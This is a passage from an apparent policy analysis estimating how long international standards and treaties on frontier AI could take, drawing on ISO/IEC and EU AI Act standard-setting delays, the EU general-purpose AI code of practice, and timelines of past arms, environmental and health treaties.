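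ISO/IEC 42102 bears more directly on frontier models. It is meant to provide a common way to describe an AI system's methods and capabilities, which any international capability threshold would need. ISO/IEC registered the project, which it called a "taxonomy", on 23 August 2023, about a year before the first reasoning models. In October 2024, SC 42 backed a nine-month extension that moved publication to 30 April 2027. The United Kingdom objected, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024).

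According to ISO/IEC records, the draft reached the enquiry stage on 13 April 2026. By then its title had changed, and ISO/IEC now describe a "framework of descriptors" rather than a taxonomy. This looser format can probably accommodate new kinds of system more easily than a fixed classification. Germany took public comments on the ISO/IEC (2026) draft until 7 September. If SC 42 meets its April target, the project will have taken 44 months.

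At the same October 2024 meeting, SC 42 gave more time to four other documents, on AI-enhanced nudging, quality models, the verification of AI systems, and AI in health care. These cases suggest that 40 to 44 months is not unusual, though they do not give a base rate for delay because the resolutions do not show how many projects were on time. At that pace, if members approved a standard on dangerous capabilities in March 2027, it would come out between July and November 2030.

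### How Europe's AI standards delayed the AI Act

In May 2023, while the AI Act was still a bill, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, to write standards for the Act's high-risk rules. Those rules cover, for example, AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a school place, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as toys and medical devices. CEN and CENELEC missed the original deadline, which Smith gives as August 2025. Meeting it would have left companies a year before the first high-risk rules applied.

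Their technical boards responded in mid-October 2025 with what CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* calls an exceptional package, aimed at having the standards available by the last quarter of 2026:

- A small group of experts who were already active in the work would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then see the drafts for information and final comments.
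- If a draft passed the public enquiry vote, CEN and CENELEC could skip the formal vote that normally follows. The experts would deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard.

The acceleration came too late to keep the Act on schedule. On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the Act. Legislators adopted it on 29 June 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk rules would have applied. The law firm Cooley cites the delayed standards as the main reason for postponing those rules.

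| Part of the AI Act | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI built into products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

The Commission proposed the original Act in 2021. It will take full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), about seven years after the proposal.

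The acceleration has produced its first results. CEN and CENELEC planned to open the enquiry on EN 18286, a quality management standard, in the weeks after their October decision. *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, an article on the Spanish engineering site Ingenieros.es, reports that the Commission announced on 19 October 2026 that it had listed the standard in the Official Journal. EN 18286 became usable as a harmonised standard about 14 months after the original due date, and three years and five months after the Commission's request.

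That is quick for Europe. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) puts the average time for setting a standard at six years, which the Commission wants to cut to four. The comparison is rough because the average may be measured from a different starting point. Still, it suggests the AI Act's timetable was unrealistic from the beginning. The Commission's proposal would also clarify the use of "common specifications", a fallback for when standards are not ready.

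### Why the standards were late

Smith attributes the delay to the complexity of the standards, the standards bodies' limited resources and a tight schedule. The joint committee, one of the largest and most diverse in the history of European standardisation, also had to consult widely and reach consensus. In addition, the Commission asked for standards in areas where no settled technical practice existed. Smith notes that delays are common even in older fields, and that the revision of Europe's main cement standard has been under way for more than a decade.

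The October 2025 package mainly addressed committee size. A small drafting group can settle wording faster than a large committee, and skipping the formal vote saves more time. Neither measure helps the experts work out how to test whether a hiring system is accurate enough. For frontier models, the lack of established technical practice seems to be the most serious cause of delay, because even specialised testers struggle to measure what the best models can do. If so, a faster procedure would help little until someone finds adequate test methods.

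Faster standard-setting also gives fewer people a say. CEN and CENELEC say the enquiry remains open to everyone, but under the faster procedure a good objection may have to wait for the next version. On 27 November 2026, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission for more transparency in how the standards bodies develop AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

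### The code of practice for general-purpose AI

The EU took a different approach for general-purpose models, which include frontier models. The AI Act sets duties for their developers and provides for a code of practice that shows how to meet those duties until harmonised standards exist. Independent experts chosen by the Commission's AI Office began work with hundreds of participants on 30 September 2024. They published three drafts and finished the code on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the Act's deadline. Drafting took 283 days, less than a quarter of the time ISO/IEC 42001 took, and four models set records on Epoch's index during that period.

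Most of the leading Western developers signed the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, citing legal uncertainty, and no Chinese developer was among the first signatories. Companies that refuse to sign still have duties if they sell their models in the EU, because those duties come from the AI Act. The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). It can now fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

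Much of the time saved came from not needing national delegations to vote on the text, though the experts did consult companies, researchers and campaigners. But the code has less legal weight than a harmonised standard. A company can use it to demonstrate compliance, but following it does not create the presumption of compliance that following a harmonised standard would.

The code is also imprecise. The safety chapter mostly sets duties about process, and developers define their own levels of risk and decide which are acceptable, much as they did under the Seoul commitments. Commitment 8, for example, requires a developer to say who is responsible for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking its risks. More than fifteen months after the code came out, the Commission's digital department, DG CNECT, published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal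 analysis of what that commitment means and what companies should do first. According to the analysis, the clause on dividing up these responsibilities most needs clarification. So some of the work that a standards committee does before publication happened after the code took effect.

The difference in speed between the code and the standards is a little misleading. The code's safety chapter applies to perhaps a dozen companies, several of which already had safety policies that the experts could build on, while the high-risk standards have to work for thousands of firms in many industries. Still, the parts of the Act that relied on the code kept their dates, and the parts that relied on standards were postponed by 12 to 16 months. Anyone forecasting a binding international rule on frontier models should therefore ask whether it would rely on a code or on standards. Waiting for an ISO standard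 could easily add three or four years to a treaty's governance lag, unless the standards work ran alongside the negotiations.

### Do management standards age more slowly than tests?

Since a standard takes about three and a half years to write, it may be out of date when it appears. The risk is greatest for a test specification that fixes particular tasks and pass marks. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 131 days, as METR estimates, it grows about 330-fold over a 36-month project:

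$$2^{1096/131} \approx 330.$$

A test that is just hard enough for the best models when the project starts would be far too easy by publication. To avoid this, the drafters would have to choose tasks hundreds of times longer than any model could manage at the time, and they could hardly check such tasks in advance.

A management standard avoids becoming outdated as models advance because it governs the organisation instead of the model. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to assess the risks of its AI systems, and that requirement made as much sense after reasoning models appeared as before. Most of the text predates ChatGPT, and no clause depends on how capable a model is.

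ISO/IEC 42001 has aged a little. It takes many of its definitions from ISO/IEC 22989, a 2022 standard on AI concepts and terminology, which SC 42 was already amending by October 2024 to cover generative AI. But ISO/IEC 42001 cites the 2022 edition by date, and under its own rules only the cited edition applies. Marchant found the same weakness in American air-pollution law, but the damage is smaller here because an outdated definition of an AI system rarely changes what a company must do.

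However, ISO/IEC 42001 lasts well partly because it sets few requirements for outcomes. A developer chooses its own objectives and risk criteria, so it could meet every requirement and still release a model that helps someone build a biological weapon, provided it had documented and accepted the risk. The EU's code of practice has a milder form of the same weakness. A test with a pass mark would prevent more harm while it remained valid, but that might be only a year or two.

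Standards bodies could put lasting duties in a document that is rarely revised and tests in one that is updated more often, as some treaties do with technical annexes. ISO/IEC (2025), a draft specification on testing AI systems, partly does this. It covers risk-based testing and test processes and is closer to a method than a list of tasks, so someone else has to supply current tests. MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, has been able to propose new ISO/IEC projects since SC 42 gave it liaison status in October 2024. The 2026 directives also include a shorter route for adopting outside organisations' existing documents.

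Even a benchmark adopted this way would need frequent replacement. From May 2027, ISO and IEC committees will set their own review dates for each published standard, so they can review standards on fast-moving subjects sooner. But a revision, like any other project, will still have up to 36 months to reach approval. A law that refers to the latest tests from a national AI safety institute could stay current more easily than one that refers to an ISO test. An international agreement could take the same approach only if governments accepted one another's institutes or created a joint one.

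## How long past international regimes took to form

Only one AI treaty has a finished text, and it has not entered into force, so the AI record alone cannot show how long a binding rule on frontier models would take. Older treaties can serve as a reference class. Their delays are easier to compare in four intervals, because different people control each one:

1. Problem recognised to talks opened: governments have to agree that they want to negotiate.
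2. Talks to text: diplomats have to settle the wording.
3. Text to entry into force: enough states have to ratify.
4. Entry into force to working verification: somebody has to hire inspectors, obtain equipment and start checking.

### Twelve treaties, step by step

The first seven rows of the table below are major treaties on weapons, climate and health, and the last five are treaties that moved quickly from one step to the next at least once. A problem counts as recognised when a government or international body first formally calls for rules on it, and talks open when states start negotiating that particular treaty. The numbers in brackets are years since the previous step.

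| Treaty | Problem recognised | Talks opened | Text agreed | Entry into force | Working verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Oct 1958 | Aug 1965 (6.8) | Jun 1968 (2.8) | Mar 1970 (1.7) | Feb 1972 (1.9) |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Aug 1968 | Jul 1969 (0.9) | Dec 1971 (2.4) | Mar 1975 (3.3) | None |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Aug 1968 | Mar 1980 (11.6) | Sep 1992 (12.5) | Apr 1997 (4.7) | Jun 1997 (0.1) |
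| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | Apr 1954 | Jan 1994 (39.8) | Sep 1996 (2.6) | Not in force (30.2 so far) | Monitoring stations only |
| Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases | Dec 1988 | Apr 1995 (6.3) | Dec 1997 (2.7) | Feb 2005 (7.2) | 2007 (about 2) |
| Arms Trade Treaty | Dec 2006 | Jul 2010 (3.6) | Apr 2013 (2.7) | Dec 2014 (1.7) | None, reports only |
| WHO Pandemic Agreement | Nov 2020 | Feb 2022 (1.3) | May 2025 (3.2) | Not in force (1.5 so far) | None |
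| Partial Test Ban Treaty | Apr 1954 | Oct 1958 (4.6) | Jul 1963 (4.7) | Oct 1963 (0.2) | None |
| Outer Space Treaty | Dec 1958 | Jul 1966 (7.6) | Dec 1966 (0.4) | Oct 1967 (0.8) | None |
| Convention on notifying nuclear accidents | May 1986 | Jul 1986 (0.2) | Sep 1986 (0.2) | Oct 1986 (0.1) | None |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | Apr 1977 | Dec 1986 (9.6) | Sep 1987 (0.8) | Jan 1989 (1.3) | None, reports only |
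| Mine Ban Treaty | Sep 1994 | Oct 1996 (2.0) | Sep 1997 (1.0) | Mar 1999 (1.4) | None, reports only |

The first interval varies most, from about two months to almost forty years, with a median of about five and a half years. The second is steadier. Six of the seven major treaties took between 2.4 and 3.2 years to negotiate, and the median for all twelve is 2.7 years. This is probably because governments put off formal talks until they more or less agree that they want a treaty, so much of the delay from disagreement comes before the talks begin. The ten treaties that have entered into force did so a median of about nine years after the first call for rules.

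The dates in the first column involve judgement. For example, a group of Nobel laureates proposed a code of conduct on arms sales in 1997. Counting the Arms Trade Treaty from that proposal would add more than nine years to its first interval.

Few of the treaties have reached the fourth interval. Inspectors for the Chemical Weapons Convention started work five weeks after it entered into force, but only because a preparatory commission had spent four years getting ready. Inspections began almost five years after the text was agreed. The Non-Proliferation Treaty could rely on the existing International Atomic Energy Agency, but the first inspection agreement under the treaty still came almost two years after entry into force, in 1972. The agency did not discover Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme until after the 1991 Gulf War, so 1972 is too early a date if "working" means able to detect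 a serious violation.

Under the Arms Trade Treaty, states report their own arms transfers. *Arms Trade Treaty (ATT)*, a profile from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, notes that "little verification is actually in place".

### How long negotiations last

Moser and Rose (2012), in *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, studied a larger sample of 88 regional trade agreements from 1988 to 2009. They used news reports to find when governments announced each set of talks and when they reached a deal. The talks lasted 28 months (2.3 years) on average, close to the 2.7-year median for the twelve treaties above.

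Moser and Rose then estimated what speeds up or slows down a negotiation, using a Cox proportional hazards model:

$$h(t) = h_0(t)\,e^{\beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \dots}$$

Here $h(t)$ is the hazard rate of reaching a deal at time $t$, $h_0(t)$ is a baseline that all the talks share, and each $x$ is a feature of the talks, such as the number of countries. The coefficient on the logarithm of the number of countries was −0.642, so doubling the number of countries multiplies the hazard rate by $2^{-0.642}$, or about 0.64. Talks between countries from different regions had about half the hazard rate of talks within one region. Richer countries and those more open to trade finished talks sooner. By this pattern, having only two parties would speed up a frontier AI agreement between the United States and China, but their being in different regions would slow it down.

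Rounds of global trade talks got much longer as membership grew. The first round, in 1947, had 23 countries and took six months. The Uruguay round had 123 and took 91 months. The Doha round opened in November 2001 and has not reached an overall deal. The growing range of subjects probably explains part of the added length, because the early rounds dealt mostly with tariffs.

Trade talks are an imperfect guide to AI negotiations. Governments usually open trade talks because both sides expect to gain, whereas a limit on frontier training would require the leading countries to give something up.

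The measured length of a negotiation also depends on which event counts as its start. The University of Sydney's *Too many cooks spoil the treaty* (2026) puts the negotiation of the high seas treaty, which protects marine life outside national waters, at almost 20 years. According to Kravik's *An analysis of stagnation in multilateral law-making* (2021), a UN working group began discussing the subject in 2004, states agreed to seek a binding text only in 2015, and the General Assembly decided in 2017 to convene a negotiating conference. The conference first met in September 2018 and adopted the treaty in June 2023, so the formal negotiation took less than five years. Similarly, the final talks on the Partial Test Ban Treaty lasted ten days, but negotiators had first met almost five years earlier.

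International governance of frontier AI is still at the equivalent of the working-group stage. A forecaster who uses the five-year figure has to add the time states will take to agree to negotiate.

### From a finished text to entry into force

Several groups have measured how long treaties take to become binding after adoption. KEI, a nonprofit that works on intellectual property and access to medicines, compiled dates for 50 treaties. For the 21 not about intellectual property, the median time from adoption to entry into force was 1.9 years and the mean was 3.4 years.

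KEI's table mistakenly puts the Mine Ban Treaty's entry into force in 2009 instead of 1999, making the wait 11.4 years instead of 1.4. Correcting the error lowers the mean wait to 2.9 years but barely changes the median, which is a good reason to prefer medians for small sets of treaties.

Environmental treaties have been slower. *Post-Negotiation Impasses in the Environmental Domain* (Korula, 1992) examined 61 treaties adopted after 1972 and 31 European parties, counting the European Community as one. On average, a treaty became binding on a party 4.2 years after adoption, with atmospheric treaties taking 2.5 years and river and marine pollution treaties 5.2 years. *Environmental ratification moves* (Mazzega, 2024) found a median of 4.4 years for 49 environmental treaties adopted since 1958, and the longest wait was 17 years. The two studies measure slightly different things, since Korula's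 figure also depends on how long each country took to join.

The time a treaty takes to enter into force depends heavily on how many ratifications it requires, because ratifications accumulate slowly. In a dataset of 255 environmental treaties that opened for ratification between 1950 and 2000, a country that had not yet ratified a given treaty had only about a 2% chance of doing so in each of the first four years. The chance then fell to about 1% a year and later to almost zero.

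With about 190 countries, a 2% hazard rate gives roughly four ratifications a year. The dataset's averages are close to this, with 3 ratifications after one year, 8 after two, 12 after three and 17 after five. A typical treaty that needs five ratifications could therefore enter into force in its second year, while one that needs twenty could take more than five years.

For frontier AI, the total matters less than whether the United States and China are among the states that ratify. If a given state has a hazard rate $h$, and two states decide independently, the chance that both ratify within five years is

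$$\left(1-(1-h)^5\right)^2.$$

At the average ratification rate of 2% a year, the chance is below 1%. That is too pessimistic for a treaty the two countries negotiated themselves, because the average includes countries with little interest in the subject. But even at 20% a year, the chance is only about 45%. By the end of 2000, the United States had ratified 74 of the 255 treaties and China 50, compared with 132 for France. The gap exists partly because many of the treaties were regional, so neither country had a reason to join them.

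A signature is only weak evidence that ratification will follow. *The Politics of Treaty Signature*, by Elsig and Milewicz, covers 52 global treaties concluded between 1990 and 2005. States with larger diplomatic missions were more likely to sign, but no more likely to ratify once the researchers controlled for other factors. They explain that diplomats grow attached to a text they helped write, while ratification depends on politics at home. The United States, for example, signed the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013, never ratified it and announced its withdrawal in 2019, a year before China joined.

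### How the reference class changes the answer

These studies give different answers largely because they count different treaties. Elsig and Milewicz found that states were 43% to 45% more likely to ratify security treaties than environmental ones. Their security category includes treaties on crime and diplomatic relations, so the finding may be weak evidence about arms control.

Even two treaties on the same subject can take very different amounts of time to enter into force. The World Health Organization's tobacco convention needed 40 ratifications and entered into force 1.8 years after adoption. Its protocol on illicit tobacco trade also needed 40 parties but took almost six years. States adopted it in 2012 and it entered into force in 2018, according to *The WHO FCTC’s lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health*.

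A forecaster should therefore choose comparisons by features that plausibly affect speed. Three matter most for a limit on frontier training:

- Whether the treaty restricts the states that lead in the technology. The Non-Proliferation Treaty mostly restricts states without nuclear weapons, and the five states it recognises as nuclear powers kept theirs. A limit on frontier training would bind the leaders.
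- Whether inspectors need access to private industry. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened commercial chemical plants to inspection, which the Outer Space Treaty had no need to do.
- Whether a few particular states must join for the treaty to work.

On all three, the closest match in the table is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which also took the longest of the treaties that entered into force, at almost 29 years from start to finish. This is a reason to expect a verified limit on training to take longer than the median treaty, though one case is not enough for a base rate and the Cold War caused much of the delay. An agreement that only required companies to report incidents would be more like the convention on notifying nuclear accidents.

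### Failed and unfinished negotiations

Published figures understate how long international agreements take to negotiate, partly because they leave out talks that failed. Moser and Rose's average, for example, covers only signed trade agreements. A list of arms control treaties would also leave out failures. States negotiated a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention from 1995 until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. They also agreed in 1995 to negotiate a ban on producing nuclear material for weapons, but they have never produced an agreed text.

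A forecast can allow for failure by splitting the estimate in two. If $s$ is the share of comparable talks that ever produce a text, and $F(t)$ is the share of successful talks that finish within $t$ years, then

$$P(\text{text within } t \text{ years}) = s\,F(t).$$

Nine of the twelve treaties in the table reached a text within three years of opening talks, so $F(3)$ is 75%. If only 60% of comparable talks succeed, the chance of a text within three years is 45%. The 60% is an assumption, and the true rate is hard to measure because abandoned talks often have no clear end date.

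The second bias is right-censoring, in which the present date cuts off unfinished cases. Korula left out the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea because it had not entered into force by June 1992. It entered into force in November 1994, almost twelve years after its adoption, a wait nearly three times Korula's average.

KEI's averages also omit treaties that were not in force when it compiled its table. Two have since entered into force. The Hague convention on choice of court took 10.3 years and the Beijing treaty on audiovisual performances took 7.8, both far above the averages.

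Treaties that have not yet entered into force (censored cases) are still informative, because each sets a minimum for how long its wait will be. The ten treaties in the table that have entered into force waited 22 years in total. That is a rate of about 0.45 entries a year, or a 36% chance that a waiting treaty enters into force in any one year. Adding the time that the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty and the Pandemic Agreement have already waited brings the total to 54 years, which lowers the rate to about 0.18 and the yearly chance to 17%.

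Almost all of this change comes from the test-ban treaty. The median wait rises only from 1.6 to 1.7 years. Treaties that enter into force usually do so within a few years, but some stall for decades. A forecast should therefore treat stalling as a separate possibility, especially if the text requires particular states to ratify.

### Has treaty-making slowed down?

*When Structures Become Shackles* (Pauwelyn, Wessel and Wouters, 2014) counted the new multilateral treaties deposited with the UN Secretary-General. It found 34 to 37 in every decade from the 1950s to the 1990s, 20 between 2000 and 2010, and none from 2011 to 2013. In a broader UN database, the number of multilateral treaties also fell, from 406 in the 1990s to 262 in the 2000s.

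The count of zero for 2013 cannot be right for the whole year, because states adopted the Arms Trade Treaty and the Minamata Convention on mercury that year. Kravik's article also makes the decline look much steeper than it was. It states that no year before 2000 had fewer than 34 new treaties, but Pauwelyn and colleagues give 34 as the figure for a decade. The actual drop was from about 3.5 treaties a year to about two.

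Some of the decline may also reflect a shift towards less formal cooperation. Pauwelyn and colleagues argue that governments increasingly use informal networks and non-binding standards. They note that the number of ISO standards grew from under 10,000 in 2000 to more than 19,000 by 2014. Mazzega reports that environmental law has similarly moved towards regional or bilateral agreements with more flexible goals over the past 15 years.

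Kravik, who worked at the Norwegian foreign ministry, blames the lack of new treaties more on the great powers than on a lack of interest. Many states still try to negotiate treaties, but the United States, Russia and China cannot agree on new binding rules or do not want any. When other states go ahead without them, the resulting treaty can have little effect on its main target. Countries holding about 90% of the world's cluster munitions, for instance, stayed out of the talks that led to the 2008 ban.

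Kravik also explains that the law of the sea kept developing because small coastal states control large areas of ocean, which gives them leverage over larger countries. In frontier AI, by contrast, control is concentrated, since almost all the developers are in two countries.

The main weakness in Kravik's evidence is the choice of cases. The article focuses on fields where law has fallen behind events, which is where one would expect to find failed negotiations. Kravik was also too pessimistic in predicting that a UN cybercrime treaty would attract few states beyond those that had voted to start the talks. The General Assembly adopted the text without a vote in December 2024.

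That negotiation took 2.8 years from its first session. The Arms Trade Treaty took 2.7 and the Pandemic Agreement 3.2, all within the usual range for older treaties. Once talks begin, they do not seem to take much longer than they used to. The slowdown is more likely to affect how often governments open talks and how often the talks succeed, so a forecaster should lengthen the first interval and lower $s$ rather than lengthen the second.

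### Do treaties achieve their aims?

A treaty can enter into force on time and still accomplish little. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, summarises a review they and their colleagues published in *PNAS* in 2022. The review gathered 224 studies of treaties' effects. Only 82 of the studies, covering 53 treaties, reported enough detail for the team to combine their results, according to *Do International Treaties Work?*, a Nautilus interview with Poirier.

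Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects, but the team found no measurable progress from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security.

Treaty design seemed to make some difference. Outside trade and finance, enforcement provisions, such as financial penalties or expulsion, were the only design choice associated with better results, while oversight, transparency and complaint procedures were not. Treaties negotiated in smaller forums also did better.

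These findings are discouraging for AI agreements that rely on companies or states to report their own conduct, which are the easiest to negotiate. A small agreement among the countries with frontier developers looks more promising, provided it includes penalties.

These findings are not enough to conclude that a frontier AI treaty would fail. To compare outcomes as different as child labour and pollution, the team converted each study's result into a Z-statistic, which measures how clearly an effect stands out from random variation. A Z-statistic depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the effect, so a treaty with a modest real benefit can look like a failure when there are few data points. The sample also covers only 53 of the roughly 250,000 treaties that exist.

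Another difficulty is that states choose which treaties to join. Comparing members with non-members overstates a treaty's effect if states mostly join treaties they would have obeyed anyway, and can understate it if they write treaties mainly for the hardest problems. Researchers have argued for decades about the size of the overstatement. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), a reply in this debate, accepted that selection bias was a problem but maintained that treaties can constrain states as well as attract those already willing to comply.

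Researchers also disagree about what counts as success. *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements*, a review of 20 years of research, notes that some analysts judge a treaty by whether it solved the problem, and others by whether it changed policy or behaviour. It also distinguishes "benign" problems, where states want much the same thing, from "malign" ones, where their interests conflict. Some analysts consider ozone a benign problem for the European Community, which helps explain why it met its targets quickly. Limiting frontier training looks much more malign, because each country gains if the other stops and it does not.

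### A range for each interval

The ranges below are judgements based on the twelve treaties and the larger studies. The typical values describe treaties that completed the interval.

| Interval | Typical time | Usual range | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem recognised to talks opened | 5 years | 1 to 10 years | Great powers refuse to negotiate |
| Talks to text | 2.5 to 3 years | 1 to 5 years | Talks collapse without a text |
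| Text to entry into force | 2 to 4 years | 1 to 7 years | A state whose ratification is required does not ratify |
| Entry into force to working verification | 0 to 2 years, if preparation starts early | 0 to 4 years | Most treaties never get inspectors |

The range for verification is the least certain because it rests on three treaties. All three had an existing or preparatory organisation to build on. Verification started about four to nine years after each treaty's text was agreed.

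Adding up the four lower ends and the four upper ends would make the range unrealistically wide, because few treaties are fast or slow at every step. The Outer Space Treaty, for example, took more than seven years to reach formal talks and then little more than a year to enter into force. A simulation that draws a separate duration for each interval would give a more realistic range, as long as it also allows some treaties to fail or get stuck.

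A forecast should also account for the time already spent. If governments first formally recognised the problem of frontier AI at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the first interval has lasted just over three years without formal talks. Four of the twelve treaties had reached talks within that time. The other eight took a median of about seven years, which would put the start of talks on frontier AI around the beginning of 2031. Eight cases are too few for a precise date, but the quickest cases become less useful as a guide with each year that passes without a mandate to negotiate.

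## Why some international rules arrived quickly

Governments sometimes move much faster than the usual ranges. The table shows how long four such cases took, counting from the event that prompted the final effort. The 2008 financial crisis has two rows because it led to a new body quickly but new bank rules slowly.

| Rule | Trigger | Text agreed | Took effect | Months from trigger to effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
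| Convention on notifying nuclear accidents | Chernobyl explosion, 26 Apr 1986 | 26 Sep 1986 | 27 Oct 1986 | 6 |
| Financial Stability Board | Lehman Brothers collapse, 15 Sep 2008 | 2 Apr 2009 | 2 Apr 2009 | 7 |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | Cuban missile crisis, Oct 1962 | 25 Jul 1963 | 10 Oct 1963 | 12 |
| Montreal Protocol | Paper reporting the ozone hole, May 1985 | 16 Sep 1987 | 1 Jan 1989 | 44 |
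| Basel III bank rules | Lehman Brothers collapse, 15 Sep 2008 | 16 Dec 2010 | From 1 Jan 2013 | 52 |

These rules seem to have arrived faster than they did if we count only from the last event that triggered them. Governments had been calling for a test ban since 1954 and for action on the ozone layer since 1977. The cases were also chosen because they were fast, so they suggest what helps but not how often it works.

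### What was ready before each trigger

When the Chernobyl reactor exploded, the Soviet Union did not warn its neighbours, and workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout two days later. On 21 May 1986, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) decided to have experts draft two agreements, one on notifying other countries of an accident and one on emergency help. According to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986), experts from 62 countries met in Vienna on 21 July and settled both texts by 15 August.

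The experts could work that fast because much of the thinking was already done. *Multilateral conventions*, Watanabe's 1987 article in the agency's own magazine, lists model agreements on emergency help from 1967, European agreements on speedy notification from 1977 onward, and two sets of guidelines from 1984 and 1985, the latter on which events a country should report. The experts also limited what countries must report. A country must report an accident that could send dangerous radioactive material across a border, but reporting other accidents, such as those with nuclear weapons, is voluntary.

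The test ban negotiators finished quickly in 1963 because they set aside underground tests, which had held up the talks for years. The United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspected tests, and the Soviet Union would accept only a few visits a year. In August 1962, the United States and Britain proposed banning tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect explosions with its own instruments. The Soviet Union rejected the draft, but the missile crisis two months later made John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev keener on an agreement, and in July 1963 Khrushchev accepted a ban of that scope. Only three governments had to ratify the treaty. It left them free to test underground, which they did for decades. France and China did not sign and went on testing in the atmosphere.

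After Lehman Brothers failed, the leaders of the G20 group of large economies created the Financial Stability Board by enlarging a forum that had existed since 1999. A committee of bank supervisors dating from the 1970s wrote Basel III, which makes banks hold more capital against losses. Neither required a treaty, so parliaments did not have to ratify them, and national regulators could write most of the rules into domestic law using powers they already had. Even so, the committee did not finish the last part of the Basel III package until December 2017.

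Substitutes for CFCs, the main ozone-destroying chemicals, mostly weren't ready when the Montreal Protocol was signed, although people often explain the treaty by saying they were. Birmpili (2018), then head of the UN's ozone secretariat, writes in *Montreal Protocol at 30* that in the 1980s the alternatives either did not exist or seemed too costly or unfeasible. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) argue in *There's Money in the Air* that international rules offered DuPont, the largest CFC producer, a more profitable market in new chemicals just as CFCs were becoming less profitable. DuPont spent $500 million on developing substitutes over the next few years, according to MIT Technology Review. Public pressure probably mattered less. Dialogue Earth cites an American poll from the winter after the signing in which ozone depletion ranked only fourteenth.

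The Montreal Protocol at first required only a freeze on CFC use, followed by a cut of half by the end of the 1990s. In November 1992, just over five years after signing it, governments changed the target to a complete phase-out in richer countries by 1996.

### Legal devices that save time

That tightening was possible because the ozone treaties were designed for later additions. The Vienna Convention of 1985 is a framework treaty, in which states agree on aims and procedures and leave the hard limits to later protocols. According to ADST, an archive of American diplomats' recollections, the convention said very little about emissions. The Montreal Protocol added limits 30 months later. A framework does not guarantee a quick protocol, though. The Kyoto Protocol to the 1992 UN climate convention entered into force only in 2005.

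The Montreal Protocol also lets its parties tighten limits on chemicals it already covers without a new round of ratifications. The text is in the Centre for International Law's *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987). The process works as follows:

1. Expert panels review the evidence at least every four years.
2. Any party can propose an adjustment, which the secretariat circulates at least six months before a meeting.
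3. The parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others.
4. The decision binds every party, including those that voted against it, normally six months after the official notice.

In London in June 1990, the parties to the Montreal Protocol adopted both adjustments and an amendment. The adjustments took effect about eight months later, on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The amendment, which added new chemicals and needed ratification, took about 25 months and entered into force in August 1992. An AI treaty could use adjustments to change a computing-power threshold, although at the recent pace about five record-setting models would appear in eight months.

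Under tacit acceptance, an amendment takes effect on a set date unless enough states object. The main treaty on safety at sea has used this procedure for technical amendments since its 1974 version. Under the 1960 version, an amendment needed acceptance from two thirds of the parties, and none of those adopted between 1966 and 1973 ever took effect. Now a technical amendment takes effect unless more than a third of the parties object, or parties with at least half the world's merchant tonnage do. After the attacks of September 2001, governments used this procedure for a security code for ships and ports. They adopted the code in December 2002, and it took effect in July 2004.

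Provisional application lets a state follow a treaty before the treaty formally binds it. The nuclear accident convention allows this from the day of signature. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the basis of the postwar trading system, was applied provisionally from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995. However, a state can usually end provisional application easily, as Russia did with the Energy Charter Treaty in 2009.

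A treaty can also set a low bar for entry into force. The accident convention needed the consent of only three states, a signature could count as consent, and the treaty took effect thirty days later, according to the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). A low bar suits a warning system, which is useful even with few members. It would work poorly for a limit on training, because three states without frontier developers could bring the treaty into force without constraining anyone who trains frontier models.

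The Montreal Protocol handled that problem better by requiring eleven ratifications from parties that together accounted for two thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled. An AI treaty could use shares of computing power instead. Since the United States hosts most of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, a treaty with a two-thirds rule could not take effect without US ratification, but it might not need China's.

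These devices mostly save time after governments have agreed to negotiate. They do much less to shorten the period before formal talks. That period varies in length more than any other, and a crisis could make the most difference there.

### The argument that only a crisis will open the way

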